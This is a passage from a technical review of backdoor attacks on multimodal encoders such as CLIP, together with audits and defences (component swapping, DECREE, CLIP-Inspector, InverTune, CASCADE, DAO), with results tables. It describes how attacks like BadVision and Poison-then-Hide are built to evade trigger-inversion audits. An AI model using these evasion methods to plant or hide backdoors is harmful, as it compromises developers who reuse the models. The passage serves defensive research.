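Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that shares the name BadCLIP with the one by Liang and colleagues but leaves both encoders unchanged. It targets prompt learning, a way to adapt CLIP to a new task with a few labelled images. A small network takes each image's vector and produces vectors that replace words such as "a photo of a" in the class prompts. The attacker trains this network together with the trigger, a faint noise pattern. The pattern changes an image's vector, and the network also changes the text vectors of the classes that CLIP compares it with. Together, these changes bring the image close to the target class.

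The change on the text side matters most for classes absent from the attacker's training data. For these classes, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time on average, but 2.2% of the time when Bai and colleagues used learned prompts that stayed the same for every image.

Because the encoders are clean, Xiang and colleagues tested the attack by removing its malicious prompts, its trigger, or both. The attack success rate was 100% with both present, 10.0% with only the prompts, 10.0% with only the trigger and 10.2% with neither. An audit that swapped only CLIP's two encoders would have missed this backdoor.

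The attack also depends on the application keeping the prompt generator. With it, Bai and colleagues reached a retrieval score of 98.3% using triggered images as queries, while DIFE's standard retrieval test gave 0.1%. The audit also lists 100% success for a classifier that reuses CLIP's image vectors, which would be surprising for an untouched encoder. According to the appendix, this attack's classification test used the malicious prompts, so the 100% probably comes from the complete attack.

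### BadTextTower

None of the five attacks had its backdoor in the text encoder, so Xiang and colleagues built one that did, called BadTextTower. It changes only the text encoder, so the image vectors stay where they were. A car prompt with a meaningless trigger string gets a vector close to that of an aeroplane prompt. Other terms in the loss keep ordinary prompts near their old positions and stop the triggered prompt from matching pictures of anything except aeroplanes.

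To measure the attack, Xiang and colleagues replaced the normal car prompt with the triggered one and classified pictures of aeroplanes. The triggered car prompt scored higher than every other prompt, including the one for aeroplanes, on 99.1% of the pictures, a share they call the query hijack rate. In the swap test, this rate was 99.1% whenever the text encoder was poisoned and 0.1% whenever it was clean, regardless of the image encoder.

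The effect carried over to COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. The test used 200 queries about cars and a pool of 5,000 images, 250 of which matched aircraft terms. Without the trigger, no query returned an aircraft image in the top five. Adding the trigger put one in the top five for every query and in first place for 52.5% of them. For one query, the highest-ranked aircraft image moved from rank 886 to rank 1.

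In another test, a clean image generator produced 500 groups of six pictures, and CLIP chose the picture in each group that best matched a prompt. Poisoned CLIP chose the attacker's target in every group, compared with 24.8% of groups for clean CLIP. A poisoned CLIP can therefore make an application deliver the attacker's picture even when the image generator is clean.

A classifier that used only BadTextTower's image vectors chose the target class 0.17% of the time. This shows that the image encoder is practically unchanged, but it is little evidence about the backdoor, because such a classifier can't receive a text trigger. DIFE's main table correctly marks the combination as not applicable. The comparison with earlier attacks in COCO retrieval has a similar flaw. Most of those attacks score exactly 0.000, but they have no text trigger that a query could contain.

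The hijack rate alone can't locate a backdoor. In a control where Xiang and colleagues trained only the image encoder towards the same goal, the rate was again 0.991, but the reranking gain was much smaller, at 0.215 compared with 0.965. Training presumably moved the aeroplane pictures towards the triggered prompt instead of the prompt towards the pictures. So a trigger can enter as text while the backdoor is in the image encoder, and an auditor has to test the two separately.

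### When one trigger crowds out another

An attacker can also train a model with triggers in several modalities at once. One might expect the triggers to reinforce each other, but Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found that the text trigger usually did nearly all the work. They call this backdoor modality collapse. (This group is separate from those behind the PandaGPT and *Under the Skin* attacks.)

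Wang and colleagues studied InstructPix2Pix, which edits a photograph according to a written instruction. It is a diffusion model, meaning that it produces pictures by removing noise step by step. Poisoned training examples taught it to produce a fixed picture, such as a cat, in response to a visual trigger, a word, or both. They scored each output by its CLIP similarity to the attacker's picture minus its CLIP similarity to the correct result. This score is $v(\varnothing)$ without triggers, $v(I)$ with the image trigger, $v(T)$ with the text trigger and $v(I,T)$ with both.

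Their attribution score is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For the image trigger it is

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

This averages what the image trigger adds to a clean input and what it adds when the text trigger is already there. The text score $\phi_T$ has the same form with the roles exchanged. The interaction score measures whether the two triggers together do more than the sum of their separate effects:

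$$J=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

Across three pairs of triggers and six poisoning schemes, the text trigger's attribution ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, and the image trigger's ranged from 0.004 to 0.14. The interaction was always negative, from −0.006 to −0.22.

Wang and colleagues interpret the negative values as redundancy or interference, and the scores fit redundancy better. In one scheme, which paired eyeglasses in the picture with the word "anonymous" in the text, the scores were 0.106 for the image, 0.891 for the text and −0.219 for the interaction. The formulas imply that the image trigger alone raised the output score by about 0.22, the text trigger alone by 1.00, and both together by 1.00, so the image trigger added nothing to the text trigger's effect.

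The image triggers worked between 61% and 78% of the time in models trained with only an image trigger, compared with 99.6% for text triggers. Wang and colleagues suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent gradients, so the model learns the word first. Once it responds to the word, the loss on examples with both triggers is low, and further training does little to teach it the image trigger. They also suggest that training may discard small visual details that are hard to align with text.

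The first explanation can't account for all the results. Half of the schemes included poisoned examples with only the image trigger, which a model couldn't fit by responding to a word. The image trigger's attribution stayed at or below 0.14 in those schemes too, so the image trigger may also be harder to learn when a text trigger is present.

*BackdoorVLM* reports a similar imbalance in two models that answer questions about images. After training with both triggers, the text trigger alone caused refusals at least 99.8% of the time, and the image trigger alone never did. However, a small patch also failed to cause refusals in LLaVA when it was the only trigger used, at the same 1% poisoning rate. The apparent dominance of text may therefore be partly due to a weak image trigger.

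The imbalance was smaller when the backdoor made the model misname what it saw. In one such attack on LLaVA, the text trigger worked 47.7% of the time, the image trigger 8.3% and both together 62.5%. The joint rate exceeds the sum of the separate rates, so the interaction isn't always negative. An auditor who tests the triggers only together could miss either pattern, and might recommend filtering images even though the text trigger works without the image trigger.

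### From two components to three

*Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) reports a related audit of a speech model with an audio encoder, a connector and a language model. The trigger, the sound of a typewriter key, made the model transcribe any recording as a fixed sentence or label the speaker's emotion as anger.

The audit tested each component in two ways. The first trained that component on poisoned data while the other two stayed clean and frozen. The second took the component from a fully poisoned system, froze it, and trained the other two on clean data, as a developer who reuses a published component might do.

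| Component | Poisoned alone: transcription | Poisoned alone: emotion | Reused: transcription | Reused: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 17.2% |

The encoder alone can carry either backdoor, but only the emotion backdoor clearly survives when the rest of the system is trained on clean data. Some of the 19.1% and 17.2% may be ordinary errors, since these models recognised the emotion correctly in only 69% and 53% of clean recordings.

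Fortier and colleagues compared the vectors of recordings with and without the trigger to see where the transcription backdoor disappeared. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62 after the poisoned encoder, but they were almost identical after the retrained connector. In the emotion task, the similarity rose only to 0.93 after the connector, so part of the trigger's effect reached the language model. They suggest that a false transcript conflicts too strongly with clean data to survive retraining, whereas several emotions can be plausible for the same voice. Because the same compromised encoder can look harmless in one task and dangerous in another, an audit that tests only one task may miss it.

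### What the auditor already has to know

In the main DIFE experiments, the auditor knows the trigger and the attacker's target, and has a clean copy of each component. A buyer of an unfamiliar model knows neither the trigger nor the target, and finding them is a separate problem. Swapping is most useful to developers who have fine-tuned a public model on data they no longer trust, because they can use it to find which component to restore.

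The range of models is also narrow. The main tests use one small CLIP model and ten classes of tiny photographs, supplemented by COCO and the generated images. Xiang and colleagues used the swap results to predict which uses of the model each backdoor would appear in, and all four predictions that followed the simple rule were right. One was for BadTextTower, which they had designed to be in the text encoder. The other two attacks needed separate treatment. Results could be less clear for larger encoders, or for attacks built to spread a backdoor over several components.

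The following plan for three or more modalities combines the tests on CLIP, diffusion and speech models and extrapolates them to a system such as PandaGPT. None of these studies ran the whole plan.

| Step (extrapolated) | What the auditor does | What the result would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| List the routes | Notes, for each input modality and each use, whether a trigger can enter and what success would be | Combinations without a route are not applicable |
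| Test single triggers | Adds a trigger to one modality at a time | A rise above the untriggered rate shows a channel that works alone |
| Test combined triggers | Adds triggers to pairs of modalities, then to all | A joint effect above the sum suggests a backdoor that needs several triggers |
| Remove one suspect part | Replaces one encoder, the connector or the language model with a clean copy | If the effect disappears, the backdoor needs that part |
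| Insert one suspect part | Puts one suspect component into a clean system | If the effect appears, that part can carry the backdoor alone |
| Replace several parts | Repeats the replacement with pairs when no single one works | If only a pair removes the effect, each part may hold its own copy |
| Retrain around a part | Trains the connector on clean data behind a suspect encoder and tests every task | The effect that remains is what a developer would inherit |
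| Run a clean control | Sends the same triggered inputs through a fully clean system | Success here doesn't come from the backdoor |

The language model belongs on the list of components to swap, even in an audit of images. In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues used images to trigger text backdoors, and replacing the vision encoder would not remove those backdoors. The clean control matters most for inputs computed one at a time, because such inputs often steered PandaGPT even when it had no backdoor.

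The number of tests needed to cover every combination of clean and suspect parts doubles with each part. A system with ImageBind's six encoders, a connector and a language model needs 2⁸, or 256. Replacing each part of the suspect system in turn with a clean one, and inserting each suspect part in turn into the clean system, takes 16 tests, plus one each for the fully clean and fully suspect systems. The replacement encoders also have to share the same embedding space. A clean audio encoder trained to match a different image encoder from ImageBind's would fail for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

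## Searching an encoder for an unknown trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can try trigger inversion, which needs only the encoder and some ordinary inputs. If the search finds one very small change that makes the encoder treat any input as if it carried a trigger, the encoder may have a backdoor.

### The smallest patch that makes images look alike

The idea of searching for an unknown trigger comes from work on classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, computes for each class the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others is probably the target of a backdoor.

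An encoder has no classes to search one by one. An auditor could train a classifier on the encoder's vectors and scan that instead, but this can fail when the classifier's task doesn't include the attacker's target, as Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They backdoored an encoder so that images with the trigger resembled a picture of the house number 1. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in a classifier of house numbers, but not in classifiers of traffic signs and everyday objects built on the same encoder.

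The DECREE method needs neither labels nor a known target. It works because a backdoored encoder gives unrelated images similar embeddings when they carry the trigger. In a clean encoder, the embeddings of random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.22, and adding a white square to every image raised it only to 0.29. In an encoder with a backdoor for that square, adding it raised the similarity from 0.24 to 0.99.

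DECREE looks for a patch with the same effect. It changes each image $x$ to

$$x'=(1-a)\odot x+a\odot t$$

where $t$ is a pattern, $a$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how much of it the pattern replaces, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search then solves

$$\min_{a,\,t}\ \|a\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

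where $E$ is the encoder, $N$ is the number of images in a batch and $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of all the values in $a$. Dividing that sum by the number of pixels gives the share of the image that the patch replaces. DECREE flags the encoder if this share is below 0.1.

The search has a solution for every encoder, because a patch that covers the whole picture makes all images identical. A clean encoder still responds to whatever remains visible, so the patch has to cover much of the image. A small patch can be enough for a backdoored encoder, which has learned to let a small area override the rest.

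The patch that DECREE finds can be much smaller than the attacker's. When the trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the image, DECREE found a patch covering 3.7%, and when the square covered 19.1%, it found one covering 4.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, which would explain why a threshold of 0.1 also detects larger triggers.

### The results in 2023

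Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 image encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 with a backdoor and 2 of the 111 without one. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds, and 50 unlabelled images were enough in one test. The images didn't have to come from the encoder's training data.

All three misses were CLIP encoders with a text target, captions containing the word "one". DECREE found 9 of the 12 encoders backdoored this way and correctly passed 12 clean ones, an accuracy of 87.5%. Feng and colleagues point out that the attack used many different captions, such as "a photo of a …" and "a blurry photo of a …", so the triggered images cluster less tightly than they do around a single target picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because the captions for "truck" and "priority" used the same templates, and DECREE found all 24 encoders backdoored with those captions.

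A text target may still be harder to detect in general. In the CLIP models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned with varied captions, images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78. DECREE requires 0.99, so in a model like theirs it would have to find a patch that produces higher similarity than the attacker's own.

Feng and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that trained the encoder to spread the triggered images apart. With moderate spreading, the patch size rose to 0.14 and DECREE missed the backdoor, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. More spreading reduced the success rate to 31%. At the time, this suggested that an attacker had to choose between a reliable backdoor and a hidden one.

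### Training an encoder to ignore the search

BadVision, the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), avoids that choice. It still gives triggered images similar embeddings, but makes it hard for a search to find any other change to the images that has this effect. The trigger is faint noise over the whole image, which makes the encoder produce nearly the same embedding as it would for a picture the attacker chose. A chatbot built on the encoder then describes that picture instead of the real one.

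During training, the attacker repeatedly runs a search similar to DECREE's. Each search finds a noise pattern that differs from the real trigger but also makes the embeddings of different images similar. The attacker then trains the encoder to respond to that pattern as a clean encoder would. After training, only the real trigger still has a strong effect.

DECREE scored a backdoored CLIP encoder at 0.220 and a backdoored EVA encoder, trained by a different method, at 0.498, both far above the threshold of 0.1. The attack succeeded every time in LLaVA, which used the CLIP encoder, and at least 98% of the time in MiniGPT-4, which used EVA.

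A higher threshold would not help with the CLIP encoder, because the clean version scored 0.223. DECREE misses the attack because of the hiding step. Without that step, the same attack scored 0.051, and with random noise in place of the computed pattern it scored 0.093, so DECREE would have caught both versions. The trigger covering the whole image is therefore not enough to explain the failure.

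Liu and Zhang also built a version with no target picture. It pushes each triggered image away from its normal position, leaving LLaVA almost unable to describe the image. This version scored 0.157, above the fixed threshold but well below the clean encoder's 0.223, so an auditor who had measured the clean encoder might have become suspicious.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

An audit can also miss a backdoor if it takes place before the encoder is fine-tuned. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that stays dormant in the published encoder until the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning and computes a faint trigger that works on the resulting models. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the backdoor and the victim's expected task, and suppresses its response to the trigger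 before publishing the file.

In one test, the expected task was to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, and the target was "parking lot". The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time after poisoning, 0.01% after suppression and 87% after the victim's fine-tuning. The 0.01% rate is little evidence of how well the backdoor is hidden, because the suppressed model classified only 2% of clean aerial photographs correctly, about the rate for guessing. DECREE is a better test because it examines the embeddings directly. It flagged none of the five encoders before or after fine-tuning.

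The audit that matters for a developer is therefore the one after the last round of training, and any further fine-tuning requires a new audit. But a later audit with DECREE would have missed this backdoor too. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models, and the five classes it ranked as most suspicious did not include the real target.

Timing affects repairs in the same way. Pruning a fine-tuned model reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but also its accuracy from 93% to 62%. When Jin and colleagues trained the pruned model further to recover its accuracy, the attack's success rate rose to 48%.

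Before adopting an encoder, a developer could do the later audit early by fine-tuning a copy and auditing that. The trial would need data close to the intended task. In one experiment, a backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers changed 45% of predictions to the target after fine-tuning on such photographs, but only 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits. The attacker therefore has to guess the victim's task, and someone auditing a public library of encoders can't rule out such a backdoor by testing one or two tasks.

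### Looking for faint triggers

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIP-Inspector* that searches with a penalty on the total size of a patch tend to push a few pixels to extreme values and miss faint triggers. A faint image-wide trigger need not score as large under such a penalty. DECREE's measure, for example, treats mixing 3% of a pattern into every pixel the same as completely replacing 3% of the image.

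CLIP-Inspector limits how much each pixel may change instead of how many pixels change. It is designed for the kind of backdoor that Bai and colleagues planted in CLIP's prompt generator, where both encoders are clean. For each class $c$ it looks for a single noise pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_c(x_i+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c}s_{c'}(x_i+\delta)\Big]\quad\text{with every pixel value changing by at most 4}$$

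where $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $c$. The $n$ images, about 1,000 of them, have no labels and show none of the classes. CLIP-Inspector flags the model if one class is unusually easy to reach compared with the others.

CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly. If there was one model for each combination of ten datasets and five conditions (four attacks and no attack), only ten were clean, and calling every model backdoored would have been right 80% of the time. A better measure is how often a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one. This was 97% for CLIP-Inspector and 50%, no better than chance, for an adapted Neural Cleanse.

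Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to their own attack, and it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models they tried. Fine-tuning with the trigger it found reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, with an accuracy of 95%. They don't report how many clean CLIP models it flagged, so the rate of false alarms in this setting is unclear. The method also needs a list of possible target classes. Jindal and colleagues gave it 50 candidates that always included the real one.

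### Using the trigger to repair CLIP

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, use inversion mainly to remove a backdoor. Their method has three steps, and the first finds the target class without a separate search for each candidate. It computes one small change that makes the suspect model misclassify as many images as possible, without choosing a wrong answer for them. In a backdoored CLIP model, most of those errors fall on the attacker's target. The method selects the class whose share of predictions grows most:

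$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{altered}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

In a model with a backdoor for "mushroom", the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for another kind of mushroom.

In the second step, InverTune reconstructs a trigger for that class. Like DECREE, it searches for a pattern and a mask, but it balances four aims: the altered image should match the target's text, keep a vector close to the original image's, look similar to the original, and differ from it in only a small part of the picture.

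When Sun and colleagues increased the penalty on mask size tenfold, the success rate of the reconstructed trigger fell from 84% to 43% for a simple patch and from 76% to 0.05% for a faint striped pattern over the whole image. This supports Jindal and colleagues' explanation of why searches for small patches miss image-wide triggers.

In its last step, InverTune compares the network's activity on images with and without the reconstructed trigger. It finds the layers where activity differs most and the groups of neurons in them that react to the trigger. It then fine-tunes only those neurons to respond to both kinds of image in the same way, while a second loss term keeps the similarities between clean images and their texts near their old values. This step uses a single batch of 64 clean images, although the whole method uses 50,000.

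The table gives the attack success rates that Sun and colleagues measured in zero-shot classification, with the accuracy on clean images before and after InverTune.

| Attack and trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | InverTune | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, patch | 87.7% | 4.6% | 3.9% | 0.02% | 58.2%, 56.1% |
| Blended, faint overlay | 96.4% | 52.4% | 11.4% | 0.14% | 58.7%, 53.5% |
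| SIG, faint stripes | 82.6% | 36.7% | 9.9% | 0.28% | 58.3%, 54.3% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 96.2% | 25.0% | 10.9% | 0.09% | 58.6%, 54.8% |
| BadEncoder, patch | 80.1% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 1.02% | 53.1%, 55.8% |
| BadCLIP, computed patch | 98.4% | 75.2% | 21.2% | 0.49% | 58.3%, 55.3% |

InverTune did best against every attack except BadEncoder. Its abstract gives an average reduction of 97.87% in the attack success rate, but that number matches only the BadCLIP row (98.36 minus 0.49). The average reduction over all six attacks is lower, at 89.88 percentage points, mainly because some attacks were weaker to begin with. Results for the same defence also differ between papers. Liang and colleagues found that CleanerCLIP reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 1.6%, while the InverTune paper reports 21.2%.

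The repair requires reconstructing the trigger. When Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and fine-tuned with the general-purpose change from the first step, the attacks still succeeded 53% of the time on average. That change leads to the same class as the trigger, but it produces image vectors in a different region from the trigger's, so training against it leaves much of the backdoor in place.

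InverTune selects a class even when the model is clean, so the selection alone is not evidence of a backdoor. Sun and colleagues say that a clean model's errors are spread roughly evenly over the classes, so an auditor could treat a strong concentration of errors on one class as a warning. InverTune's first step also chooses from a fixed list of labels, but an attacker of CLIP can choose any text as the target.

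### Encoders for sound, depth, heat and motion

All these tests used image encoders, so none covers audio, depth, thermal or motion data. The survey by Kuniyilh and Machacy suggests that an auditor would also have few known backdoors in encoders for these other types of data on which to try a search. Any account of how inversion would work for these encoders is therefore extrapolation.

The search needs a measure of trigger size. For images, the share of the picture replaced is a reasonable choice because a small sticker is easy to overlook. The table lists possible measures for other types of input.

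| Modality | Possible small trigger | Possible measure of size | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | A click or short tone | Duration, and loudness relative to the recording | Some changes to the computed sound features match no real sound |
| Depth | An object in front of the camera | Area covered, and change in distance | The same object covers more of the image when it is closer |
| Thermal | A hand warmer | Area covered, and change in temperature | If the software rescales each image, one hot spot changes every pixel |
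| Motion | A brief shake | Duration, and strength relative to normal movement | Acceleration and rotation have different units |

How the search measures a trigger's size determines which triggers it can find. Many audio encoders receive a spectrogram, a chart of loudness by time and frequency, which DECREE could process as an image. The typewriter click that Fortier and colleagues used as a trigger would be a narrow stripe covering little of the chart. A quiet hiss would fill the whole chart even if nobody could hear it, so a search that penalises area might miss it, as searches for patches miss faint noise in photographs.

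Each modality would also need its own threshold. Clean scores vary even among image encoders. Two small clean encoders scored below 0.1, while clean CLIP scored 0.223. Scores also depend on how close together an encoder places its vectors. If unrelated recordings already have a high similarity, a small change may raise it to 0.99 even without a backdoor.

To set a threshold, an auditor needs clean reference encoders with the same design as the suspect and similar training data. Suppose the auditor has $k$ references and flags a suspect that scores lower than all of them. If the suspect is clean and comparable to the references, the chance of a false alarm is $1/(k+1)$, so keeping it to 5% takes 19 references. Feng and colleagues had 111 clean image encoders. For thermal or motion data, the auditor would probably have to train the references. This takes less compute than training CLIP because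 ImageBind's image and text encoders are frozen, but each reference still needs a training run on trusted paired data.

A shared space helps an auditor because text can supply the classes for every modality. An auditor could adapt CLIP-Inspector to search for a single sound that moves any recording it is mixed into towards the sentence for a chosen class. But sounds in ImageBind match their own labels only weakly, so a clean encoder might also be easy to steer and cause false alarms.

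In a text encoder, a search can't adjust a trigger in small steps as it does with pixels, because words are discrete. Feng and colleagues list text triggers among the cases that DECREE can't handle, so it would not find a backdoor like BadTextTower.

All of these searches also assume a fixed trigger that works on many inputs. The poisoned PandaGPT connector has no such trigger, because the attacker computes a separate change for each image or sound. A search for one universal change might therefore find nothing unusual in that connector, whichever modality the auditor tested.

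## Image–caption disagreement as a filter on training data

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned pairs before training an encoder on them. In the basic attack on CLIP, the caption doesn't describe the image, so the developer might find the pair by comparing the two, without knowing the trigger or the target.

### Removing the least similar pairs

Yang and colleagues proposed the simplest such check alongside their aeroplane-for-sheep attack. The developer embeds every picture and caption with a separate, already trained CLIP model and discards pairs whose cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) exceeds a threshold. In their data, clean pairs had distances around 0.75 and false pairs around 0.85, so they set the threshold at 0.80. Without the filter, the highest-ranked aeroplane in searches for sheep came 2nd on average. When they fine-tuned only on the pairs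 that passed the filter, it came 49th, about the same as in an untouched model.

The margin is narrow because of the modality gap. Even a correct caption has a similarity of only about 0.25 to its picture, so a vague or careless caption can easily score as low as a false one.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, measured the overlap on CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million image–caption pairs from the web. They poisoned 0.5% of the pairs with each of nine attacks in turn and ranked all pairs by CLIPScore, the usual name for this kind of image–caption similarity. To catch every poisoned pair, the filter had to flag 45.84% of the clean ones on average.

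Chen and colleagues had to flag 64.77% of clean pairs to catch every poisoned one, but most poisoned pairs are much easier to catch. The filter's average AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.96. In a separate test by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, CLIPScore caught 97.7% of BadCLIP's pairs while discarding 3.6% of the clean ones. The two tests used different data, but the contrast suggests that most clean pairs flagged by mistake are flagged in order to catch the last few poisoned ones.

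The few poisoned pairs that a filter misses can be enough for an attack to succeed. Li and colleagues' own filter found 91% of the poisoned pairs from ToxicTextCLIP, the caption attack by Yao and colleagues. In a control that removed only those pairs, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing all the poisoned pairs reduced this to 1.6%.

### CASCADE

Some clean pairs have a low CLIPScore because the picture is hard to match with any caption. CASCADE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, corrects for this with an outside captioning model. The model takes the picture's embedding $x$ and predicts the embedding $\hat t$ of a fitting caption. CASCADE then compares the prediction with the embedding $t$ of the actual caption:

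$$\Delta=\left|\cos(x,\hat t)-\cos(x,t)\right|$$

Suppose a cluttered street photograph has a similarity of 0.16 to its correct caption and 0.18 to the predicted caption, a gap of 0.02. A patched photograph of a dog might have a similarity of 0.16 to its false banana caption and 0.28 to the predicted caption, a gap of 0.12. Both image–caption pairs would have the same CLIPScore.

Chen and colleagues take the prediction from the mapping network of ClipCap, a captioning model trained on COCO. According to *ClipCap* (2021), that network produces several vectors the size of a language model's word embeddings, not a single vector in CLIP's space, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they compute the first cosine. The choice of captioner seems to matter little, because four alternatives also reduced the success rate of four attacks to zero.

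CASCADE next fits a Gaussian mixture model to the gaps of all the pairs. This describes their distribution as a sum of bell curves, three in this case, each with its own mean, spread and weight $w_i$. The curve with the lowest mean should consist mostly of clean pairs. The probability that a pair with gap $z$ belongs to curve $i$ is

$$P(i\mid z)=\frac{w_i\,h_i(z)}{w_1h_1(z)+w_2h_2(z)+w_3h_3(z)}$$

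where $h_i(z)$ is the height of curve $i$ at $z$. CASCADE accepts a pair as clean if this probability exceeds 0.8 for the lowest curve. It treats the 100 pairs with the largest gaps as poisoned, and leaves the rest for a second stage. SafeCLIP, which *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) introduced, had already split data with a mixture of two curves, but it used the plain similarities.

The second stage looks only at captions. The captions of the 100 pairs with the largest gaps serve as a reference set $R$, and each doubtful caption $t$ gets a score for how little it resembles them:

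$$A(t)=1-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{r\in R}\cos(t,r)$$

CASCADE scores each reference caption in the same way against the other 99, which gives $A_1,\dots,A_{100}$. It then turns the doubtful caption's score into a conformal p-value, which depends only on how that score ranks among the others:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of references with }A_i\ge A(t)}{101}$$

If the attacker's target is "banana", another banana caption resembles the references. Many references will score at least as high as it does, so $p$ is large. A caption about a harbour scores higher than every reference, so $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. CASCADE keeps a pair only if $p$ is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05. It keeps the pairs that don't fit because its references are poisoned, whereas conformal tests for outliers usually compare new items with clean references and reject those that don't fit.

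This stage works because the attackers in these tests wrote many similar captions about one target. It also needs captions, which ImageBind's pairs of sound and video don't have. Only the first stage could be adapted to such data, using a model that predicts one modality from the other.

### Looking for isolated images

The main alternative to CASCADE does not use the picture's own caption. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, including the backdoored pairs. They then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and measure how isolated each picture is in the model's embedding space.

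Their preferred measures include DAO, short for dimensionality-aware outlier detection. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with $k=16$. The score compares this distance with the same distance for each of those neighbours:

$$\text{DAO}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{neighbours of }q}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m_o}$$

The exponent $m_o$ estimates how many dimensions the data fill around neighbour $o$. In more dimensions, a small increase in distance takes in many more points, so the same ratio is stronger evidence of isolation. A score above 1 suggests an outlier.

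A backdoor draws poisoned images into a tight cluster, but their isolation can still reveal them because the cluster lies far from everything else and a random batch contains very little of it. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 that contains one poisoned image has a 90% chance of containing no other, in which case that image's nearest neighbours are clean and distant. At 0.5%, a batch of 2,048 contains about ten poisoned images, still fewer than the $k = 16$ neighbours used for detection. At 10% it contains about 200, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are poisoned too, and DAO's AUROC for a patch trigger fell from above 0.99 to 0.65. Raising $k$ to 256 brought it back to almost 1.

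With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO had an AUROC of at least 0.987 against every attack that Huang and colleagues tried, except one that put patches only on pictures whose captions already named the target (0.971). They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model. The attack success rate fell below 1%, except for an image filter used as a trigger (9.6%) and a combination of three triggers with different targets (15%). Accuracy stayed about the same. DAO did worse with a vision transformer, where the AUROC for a faint overlay was 0.845. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest filtering with ResNet-50 even if the final model has another design.

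### Results on nine attacks

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results. The first three columns show the share of clean pairs that each method flags when it catches every poisoned pair. The remaining columns show the attack success rate after training on the pairs left after filtering.

| Attack | Flagged, CLIPScore | Flagged, DAO | Flagged, CASCADE | Success, no defence | Success, DAO | Success, CASCADE |
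|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, patch | 34.11% | 2.06% | 3.54% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Blended, faint overlay | 29.11% | 3.33% | 3.20% | 100.0% | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| Trojan, computed patch | 32.69% | 5.49% | 4.05% | 93.11% | 1.62% | 0.00% |
| ISSBA, a different faint trigger per image | 55.86% | 8.14% | 3.71% | 50.28% | 10.15% | 0.00% |
| LC, label-consistent | 40.26% | 18.94% | 11.51% | 83.58% | 0.00% | 0.84% |
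| WaNet, slight warping | 49.01% | 7.32% | 3.63% | 99.35% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| mmPoison (Yang and colleagues) | 55.14% | 11.13% | 3.77% | 17.79% | 8.73% | 0.00% |
| BadCLIP, patch matched to the target | 64.77% | 8.68% | 15.44% | 98.85% | 11.62% | 0.26% |
| SIG, faint stripes | 51.60% | 5.59% | 3.22% | 80.38% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Average | 45.84% | 7.85% | 5.79% | 80.37% | 3.71% | 0.12% |

The model's average accuracy was 58.2% after CASCADE, 56.1% after DAO, and 59.7% after training on clean data. InverTune, which instead repairs a model after it has been trained, left an average attack success rate of 0.46% and an accuracy of 55.9%.

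BadCLIP is the hardest attack for CASCADE because its patch moves the picture towards the false caption, which narrows the gap that the first stage measures. DAO doesn't use that gap and flags little more than half as many clean pairs as CASCADE, and it also does better against the plain patch. CASCADE still has the lower average, mainly because of its results on LC, mmPoison and ISSBA.

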